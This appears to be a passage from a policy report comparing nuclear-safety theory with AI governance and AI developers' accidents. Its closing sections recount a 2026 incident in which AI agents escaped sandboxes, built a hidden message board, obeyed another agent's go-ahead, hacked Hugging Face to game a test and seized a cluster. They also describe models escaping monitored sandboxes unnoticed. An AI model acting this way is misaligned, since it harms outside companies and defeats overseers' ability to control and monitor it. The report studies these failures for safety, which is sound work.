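Washington and Beijing have begun to provide a little of it. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November and speed up work on military crisis communications, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first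 AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

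Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game wanted such a channel in place before any crisis. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one.

### Inspecting without spying

A hotline reveals only what each government chooses to say, but limits on AI would require inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors have to examine a system closely to tell which it is. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination reveals far more than whether a state is obeying a treaty. Inspectors might need to see a model's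 algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. A rival could use that knowledge to copy the model or find weaknesses in the weapons that depend on it.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because nuclear technology occupies a small and fairly separate part of the economy. They can visit a power station and learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe think proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI are fundamentally flawed.

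Even nuclear inspections were hard to agree on. Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave spies an opportunity. Each government's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

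To see how much the number of inspections mattered, suppose twenty suspicious tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If five are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 60 and 92 per cent. Even a small quota can therefore expose a country that needs a series of tests. An AI developer might need only one forbidden training run, so a similar quota for data centres would be a weaker deterrent.

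Daley examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint body would compare them with inventories of chips. The agreement would make surprises less likely without limiting what anyone could build. Both sides might want this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a leader that did expect this would lose by warning its rival.

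Better tools for inspectors do not necessarily make agreement easier. Daley also sees that as AI improves at analysing records, it can detect more cheating but also work out more of a developer's secrets from the same data, a problem earlier inspectors had to a lesser degree. The developer's government will then want to release less data, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubts to demand more.

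### Verification through chips

A promising way out of the dead zone is to let inspectors verify compliance without seeing the underlying evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could confirm, for instance, that a group of chips had followed agreed limits on training, while keeping the data and algorithms private.

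Each country would have to trust that nobody had put a back door in the processor. Rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors test one finished device in every thousand. If a country slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. The chance would fall to about 10 per cent with 100 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent with one. Testing is therefore a reasonable safeguard against secret large-scale training, which needs many chips, but a poor one against theft of a finished model, for which a single compromised device may be enough. Sending devices to customers at random would make it harder for a thief to obtain the compromised one.

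Chips without the processor are a bigger problem, because a country could stockpile older chips before the agreement began or make new ones in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chips, factories and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for any left off the register. If this worked, it would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because inspectors would not need to see the inside of a model. But the register would also show a potential attacker where a rival keeps its computing power. Countries might accept this risk if they had already made their data centres hard to destroy.

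Vaynman and Volpe would rather make weapons that use AI easier to recognise than limit AI itself. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware and produce explanations that people can check. Members would withhold military AI from countries that refused. Companies might join to avoid losing government contracts, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

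A watermark can identify a system as military, but members would still have to catch cheats because an unmarked system is not necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would fail if secret cheating brought a large or lasting advantage. Like Daley's agreement, the cartel is most likely to work if reaching AGI first is not decisive. It also does nothing about a civilian model that escapes its developers' control.

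Their best historical example suggests how to combine verification with resilience. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos, while space rockets still stood in the open. The silos made the missiles harder to destroy and easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. Hardened data centres could likewise combine the two, since satellites can still see them. Mazarr's advice to conceal parts of the AI industry would undermine an agreement that relies on counting computing power, because satellites can't see hidden data centres.

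### When the danger is the state's own AI

Measures that protect an AI project from a rival have mixed effects if the project's own AI is misaligned:

| Measure | Against a rival | Against a misaligned AI inside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate data centres | One attack does less damage | People have more sites to shut down |
| Backup copies of the model | Work can resume after sabotage | People have more copies to find and delete |
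| Independent power supplies | The project survives a blackout | Cutting off the grid no longer stops the AI |
| Tight control of model weights | Theft is harder | The AI has fewer ways to spread |
| Hospitals and power grids that can run without AI | Cyberattacks do less harm | People can afford to switch the AI off |

The fifty data centres in the earlier example show how large the conflict can be. Suppose each site has a shutdown switch that works 99 per cent of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance of stopping every site is about 95 per cent with five sites and about 61 per cent with fifty. A misaligned AI might also disable all the switches at once, in which case better individual switches would not help.

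A central switch could stop all fifty at once, but a rival that gained control of it could also stop them. Aarne and Petrie recognise this danger in chips that need a licence to keep running, since a bloc that secretly controlled the licences could restrict another bloc's chips. Requiring several officials to approve a shutdown would protect the switch from saboteurs, but would also give an AI more time to spread and more people to deceive.

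Resilience outside the data centre creates fewer conflicts. "No-regret" measures such as sturdier infrastructure, which Smith and colleagues drew from the Robot Insurgency game, are therefore a better place to start than fifty hidden data centres, especially for a government unsure which danger it faces.

Investing in safety may also make a country richer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the losses from its accidents. Suppose one country reaches AGI first and gains 100 units a year from it but loses 40 a year to accidents. Another reaches AGI two years later, gains 90 a year and loses only 15. The second country catches up ten years after the first reached AGI, then stays ahead. This gives a government a selfish reason to invest in safety, provided that the leader cannot use its two-year lead to dominate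 everyone else and that no accident is too large to recover from.

*AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to hardening. It recommends that countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Other states could then intervene if the owner of an AI lost control of it, but the same vulnerability would tempt them to attack in an ordinary dispute. The regime therefore makes most sense alongside an agreement that everyone can verify.

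## Were nuclear weapons kept safe by rational caution or by luck?

Hardened sites, hotlines and inspections all depend on a government controlling its own dangerous technology. Governments have controlled nuclear weapons for eight decades, at least in the sense that no warhead has produced a nuclear explosion by accident and nobody has fired one without orders. Scholars have debated why in two separate arguments. Political scientists argue about whether nuclear weapons make states careful, in which case it might be safe for more countries to have them. Sociologists argue about whether any organisation can run a complex and dangerous system for long without a disaster, a question that now applies to AI companies too. A person can be optimistic about states and pessimistic about organisations, since leaders who dread war may still depend on a radar crew that makes mistakes.

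### Waltz's case for caution

Kenneth Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) argued that the slow spread of the bomb would probably make the world more peaceful. Governments used to start wars on a hopeful guess because they expected even defeat to be bearable. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with vague plans and little information, expecting an easy victory. A government facing a nuclear power has a much simpler calculation to make, because it only has to notice that it might lose its cities, not work out who would win. Waltz wrote that nuclear peace therefore requires only that rulers have an "aversion to running catastrophic risks," not that they be rational.

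Waltz argued that even dictators with a bomb could be deterred. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but stopped goading Britain once it looked as though British troops might come. Waltz thought that even Hitler would almost surely have been deterred in the 1930s. Hitler in 1945 is a harder case because he had nothing left to lose. Waltz answered that Hitler's subordinates might have disobeyed an order to use the bomb, and that no country would push a nuclear power to total defeat.

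Waltz also rejected Albert Wohlstetter's view that deterrence is delicate. An attacker has to destroy every weapon and be sure of having done so. In 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise 100 per cent. If a small country has ten weapons and a surprise attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. The country can improve its odds cheaply with dummies. Waltz thought ten real weapons and ten fakes might be enough, and called American estimates of what deterrence requires "absurdly high". Robert McNamara, as defense secretary, had wanted to be able to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population.

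A force this small is also easier to guard. Waltz was confident that new nuclear states would look after their weapons, because they would have "every incentive to do so". A stray warhead that hit another country might bring retaliation.

### Who handles the weapons

Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, replied that a state with an incentive to be careful may still be careless. Leaders want safety, but air forces, navies and missile units handle the weapons. These organisations follow routines, see only part of what is going on, and have their own interests, such as a larger budget or a clean record.

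Routines can expose a force that looks secure. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, which it assumed was safe from spies. The cable was marked by a sign on the beach warning fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it, and the US Navy learned enough about Soviet patrols to keep an attack submarine behind each missile submarine in the Pacific. Egypt's air force had a similar failure in 1967. It had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but it lined them up wingtip to wingtip and ended its dawn patrols at 7.30 every morning, and the Israelis attacked at 7.45.

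A military organisation's interests can do as much harm as its routines. The US Air Force preferred bombers, and in 1956 its General Curtis LeMay still ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among its priorities. Civilian officials had to threaten to give the missile programme to a separate agency before the Air Force funded it properly. China tested a bomb in 1964 but could not be confident of its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack until the early 1980s. Sagan blames this partly on officers who wanted more missiles and did little to protect the ones they had. Waltz had assumed that states would make their forces able to survive an attack because doing so was easy and plainly in their interest.

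Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was following those submarines. The Soviet Union had other weapons, and a small chance that some would survive was enough to deter an attack, as Waltz had argued. Sagan's evidence about accidents is a stronger challenge to Waltz, because a rival's fear of retaliation does not stop a tired technician from loading the wrong tape.

### Perrow's two conditions

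Sagan took much of this argument about accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, whatever precautions people take. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step quickly follows the last in a fixed order, with little slack in which to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom spreads to others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

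Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Book Review* recounts that it began when two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because of a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. Operators who trusted the light cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but the crew could not see how the faults were connected until it was too late. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even though they may be very rare.

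High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have far fewer disasters than their dangers would suggest, and asked what these did well. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists remedies that include backup systems, constant training, learning from accidents and near misses, rehearsing imagined failures, and letting the people closest to a problem act on it. The last of these is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, because few governments want missile crews to improvise. People on the spot need to improvise when a system is complex, but they also need to follow orders exactly when it is tightly coupled.

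Neither theory is easy to test. In a 2011 abstract in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow gave the Fukushima disaster as an example of what normal accidents lead to. He later decided, in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to be safe. But investigators can nearly always find somebody who didn't try hard enough, so a believer in high reliability can blame that person and keep the theory. If a system runs for decades without a disaster, Perrow can say it hasn't run long enough.

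Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise one school as too pessimistic and the other as too optimistic, and argue that both confuse reliability with safety. A missile that launches every time it receives a signal is perfectly reliable, but a false signal would cause a catastrophe. American governments asked their forces to ensure that nuclear weapons always worked when ordered and never went off otherwise. Measures that help with one of these goals often make the other harder to achieve.

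### Near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two theories against the American nuclear forces. These forces were a hard test for the pessimistic theory because their crews were disciplined, well funded and strongly motivated to avoid mistakes. Several of the worst incidents happened in one week of the Cuban missile crisis.

On 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder. The alarm spread to other bases, and one in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the signal that war had begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

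Three days later, the North American air defence command, NORAD, received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape of a simulated attack just as a real satellite came into view. The officers found the mistake only after no explosion occurred in Tampa.

Both stories give high-reliability theorists some support. An alert person caught the error in Wisconsin, and NORAD did not treat one radar report as proof of war. Perrow's followers would reply that nobody had planned for a bear or for a satellite that appeared at just the wrong moment. The Tampa alarm was also resolved by waiting to see whether the city had been destroyed, a check that no engineer would choose.

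Two other incidents from the crisis were less like accidents. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled. Nobody seems to have considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so they could fire them on their own authority. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the breach from senior commanders.

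The cover-up at Malmstrom is the strongest evidence in these cases against the high-reliability school, because an organisation cannot learn from errors that its members conceal. Sagan thinks such concealment is likely because senior officers would rather blame an operator than admit that a procedure is bad, and operators who know this keep quiet. The Air Force did not change the relevant procedures after any of the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and NORAD, and its commands repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973.

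On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system, much as the test tape had in 1962. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The independent sensors provided the safeguard that high-reliability theorists would want. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site only after this second false attack, seventeen years after the first.

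### Three safeguards that fail together

Engineers often protect a dangerous system by adding backups. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails once in 100 uses. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million uses (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the safeguards were needed once a day, a disaster would happen about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a fire, a bad software update or a crew's shared false belief, disables all three safeguards once in 1,000 times. The chance of joint failure rises roughly a thousandfold, to about 0.001001, and the same system has a disaster about every 2.7 years. Adding a fourth safeguard cuts the independent part of the risk from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the common cause, so the total falls by only 0.1 per cent. If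 the extra equipment also makes the system harder to understand, and so creates a new common cause that strikes once in 5,000 times, the total risk rises by about a fifth.

Thule, an American base in Greenland, had a radar that watched for Soviet missiles. If its signal went dead, commanders would not know whether a bomb had destroyed it or a communications link had failed, so NORAD put sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of information as well, and kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. But the bomber was part of the airborne alert force and carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed near the base and a bomb had gone off, the radar would have fallen silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would not have answered. All three would have pointed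 to a Soviet attack. Sagan reports that nobody at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined this.

On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on airborne alert caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from Thule. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials then ended the alert flights, though the Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

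Designers had worked for years to ensure that a fire or a blow would not set off a nuclear blast, so neither the caution of leaders nor pure chance explains why the bombs did not produce one. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a similar explanation for the false alarms. She writes that they led to no losses, mostly because engineers took a very conservative approach to the systems that command nuclear weapons. This supports part of the high-reliability case, but that approach depends on avoiding novelty, and it did not keep the test tape or the training data out of the warning system.

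Sagan later applied the argument about redundancy to guards at nuclear sites. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises three ways in which adding guards can backfire, and adds a fourth. The three are that guards can fail from a common cause, that each guard may slack off and rely on the others, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms. But *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* (Bunn) points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards may still bring a large benefit. The arithmetic in the example partly supports Bunn. Going from one safeguard to two cuts the risk from about 11 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, and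 after that the common cause accounts for almost all of the remaining risk.

### What the record can prove

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet test of August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in those 77 years. This record seems to be strong evidence for Waltz. The table shows how likely it would be if the chance of nuclear war were the same every year.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 50 |
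|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 99% |
| 3% | 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |

The decades without a nuclear war since 1949 all but rule out a risk of 10 per cent a year and make 3 per cent look unlikely, but they do little to separate 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought these two equally likely in 1949 should now think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher. Yet a nuclear war within a century is probable at the higher rate and improbable at the lower. The calculation also ignores that a war which killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years. A smaller nuclear war would have left many people to record it, so the record is still some evidence about the risk.

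Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of war, but less than one might hope. Suppose there were twenty serious ones. The chance of getting through them all was 82 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, and 36 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance, so surviving them is compatible with either figure. To choose between the two, a historian has to judge what else would have had to go wrong in each case. After the Tampa alarm, President Kennedy would have had to order an attack over one reported missile, which seems very unlikely. Leaders' caution therefore helps prevent accidental as well as deliberate war, because a president who will wait for more evidence adds slack to a tightly coupled system.

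Sagan compares the superpowers' record to walking across thin ice, where crossing once does not make it safe to cross again. He concludes in *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the armed forces did their job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is a little harsh on Waltz, who admitted that nobody can say nuclear weapons will never be used and argued that they prevent other wars. If the great powers without nuclear weapons would fight a conventional war every fifty years that killed 50 million people, fewer than died in the Second World War, the average would be a million deaths a year. A 1 per cent annual risk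 of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people also averages a million deaths a year, and a 0.1 per cent risk averages 100,000. So Waltz could be wrong once and still be right on balance, but only if the risk is at the low end of a range that the historical record cannot narrow. This calculation would not hold for a nuclear war that ended civilisation.

The past may also be a poor guide because the margin for error has shrunk. In the bomber era, the superpowers had hours to find out whether a warning was real. With intercontinental missiles they had about thirty minutes, and after submarines began patrolling off their coasts in the 1970s they had less than ten. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have had very little time from the start. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear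 attack. That January, American bombs hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington about it.

Waltz and Sagan disagree less about the size of nuclear forces than their titles suggest. Waltz thought small forces were enough to deter, and Sagan would like Russia and the United States to have very small ones, with the warheads in pieces, away from the missiles and under civilian control. Perrow describes a similar remedy in air traffic control, which became safer as it became less complex and less tightly coupled. But a rival might hope to destroy a few dismantled warheads in one raid, which was Wohlstetter's worry in 1958. Waltz would answer that the rival could never be sure of finding them all, though the sign on the beach at Okhotsk suggests that it might find more than their owner expects.

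## Are AI developers likely to avoid catastrophic accidents?

Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they had so much to lose. A similar argument applies to AI developers, who have reason to be careful even without regulation. A company that lost control of its AI could go bankrupt, and in the worst case its staff would die along with everyone else. A government that ran its own AGI project could lose the country.

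However, a company can lose no more than everything it has, and an accident might cost other people far more. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a three-month delay for safety work would cost it $20 billion and cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The delay would save the company an expected loss of only $10 billion, so the company skips it. If the accident would also cost everyone else $20 trillion, the delay would save the world an expected $210 billion. A government would count more of this harm, since its citizens would suffer some of it, but it has less reason to count harm to foreigners.

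Pessimists add that an organisation can fail even when its leaders want to be careful. Rivals press them to hurry, secrecy keeps warnings from people who could use them, the technology changes every few months, and nobody fully understands how the systems work.

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage gave evidence of corner-cutting by AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did, so one careless company could lower standards at all three. By 2025, companies typically described external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months before release.

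Brundage accepts that testing may have become faster partly because companies got better at it. If so, they should also have fixed more known faults before release, but Brundage sees little sign that they did. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on problems. On security, RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

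These examples are better evidence of haste than of danger. Neither fault was a disaster, and a company that releases more products to more people will have more public embarrassments even if each product is safer. Researchers who applied accident theory to AI also had limited evidence. Matthijs Maas wrote about "normal AI accidents" in 2018, and in 2023 Hendrycks and two colleagues urged AI companies to learn from high-reliability organisations, but both had to draw mainly on accidents in other industries. In 2026, AI developers had serious accidents of their own.

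### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described what happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

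OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to separate most of the agents from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software. On 12 May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed for its task, so it used this service to leave a note asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that no human had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw some of this activity.

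A second warning came on 27 June. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before. A security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff found the break-in the next day, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built another board.

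Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, because they already had answers but believed the program would check how they had got them. The program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

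Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI started an investigation that found its own agents were behind the attack. By then the agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face had already wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

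### Which safeguards failed

The shared service was a weak point in the sandboxes, but OpenAI also wasn't using all of its safeguards. It had switched off some protections to measure what the models could do. It had also left out the instructions and surrounding software that restrain its public products. Later experiments found that the instructions and software could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer.

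OpenAI also had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

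OpenAI's training had helped cause the behaviour. Customers want agents that keep working on hard problems, and OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards by cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. The agents then worked on ExploitGym, where some problems may have had no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

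OpenAI's response supports the optimists. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. Unlike the officers at Malmstrom, who had hidden their mistakes, OpenAI published its own in detail. But it took these steps after its agents had attacked another company, and three earlier warnings had not been enough.

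### Perrow's conditions and the high-reliability list

Frontier AI development clearly meets Perrow's first condition, interactive complexity. The people who set up a service for installing software had no reason to expect agents to communicate through it. An impossible task, a persistent model and a shared service were each fairly harmless, but together they produced an attack on another company. Brundage notes that researchers struggle to understand what happens inside the models, so they cannot predict such interactions by inspecting the parts.

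The case for tight coupling is less clear. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the alert that led OpenAI to the cause, and someone could have stopped the tests at any point in that time. Operators at a nuclear power station have only minutes to act. But the last stage was much faster. The agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords and access keys on a Friday, and by Sunday they had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. If agents keep getting faster, developers will have less time between a warning and the harm.

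OpenAI's record on the high-reliability theorists' list was poor before the incident and has improved since:

| Practice | Before the incident | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | Reasoning monitors and several other safeguards were off | Separate layers of network isolation, with monitors on for all tool-using training and tests of the strongest models |
| Constant training of staff | Staff on call found the message board but saw no need to stop the test | Clearer rules on when to raise a concern and who must respond |
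| Learning from near misses | Staff repaired the service but did not tell leaders about the message board | A pause in training, a public report and outside investigators |
| Rehearsing imagined failures | OpenAI had tested the sandbox but did not expect separate agents to cooperate | OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its defences |
| Letting people close to the problem act | It was unclear who could stop a run | After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

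The 30-minute rule is the most important change because staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. The rule will be hard to maintain if false alarms are common. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs but also raises a severe alert on one harmless run in 1,000. Responders would get about 100 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm stops expensive work, managers will want to raise the threshold for an alert, and after so many false alarms staff may not look closely at the next one.

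Some of the new layers will make the system more complicated, which would worry Perrow. But OpenAI also removed the shared service from this research environment and cut many of its network connections. These changes make the system simpler and more loosely coupled, as Perrow recommends.

Commercial pressure cannot explain every accident of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models to make AI safer, has no products to sell. Yet in August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that models from both companies were involved, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI's training.

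According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. High-reliability theorists would want an organisation to respond to an accident this way. But the accident happened at a safety institute, so good motives are not enough to prevent accidents.

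### When one AI watches another

Much of the industry's plan for preventing the next accident relies on AI monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. People could not read all of that text themselves. In the Hugging Face case, the outside researchers had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis, by necessity, to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

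Sagan found a common-cause problem in nuclear warning systems, where a backup adds little if it shares the weaknesses of the safeguard it backs up. Using one AI model as a backup for another creates the same problem. Developers often train their models on similar data by similar methods, so two models may well overlook the same things, particularly if one company made both.

In the incident, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as permission. A monitor built from the same model might share this weakness and accept the message too. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must be independent of one another, but it also plans to use its own models to search for weaknesses in its defences. If those models share a blind spot with the agents, the search may miss weaknesses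 that the agents would find.

So far, this is mostly a theoretical worry. When OpenAI ran its reviewing model on records of the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. A reviewing AI also has an advantage over the agent it reviews, because it has not spent days trying to pass the test. But the alert that finally exposed the agents came from a security tool that detected odd account activity, and Hugging Face had found the intrusion independently. Developers should keep safeguards like these, which do not depend on a model's judgement, even if AI monitors become very good.

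AI monitors may also become less effective. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

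Recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and when they do write it down, they are better at leaving things out if told to. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a test in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

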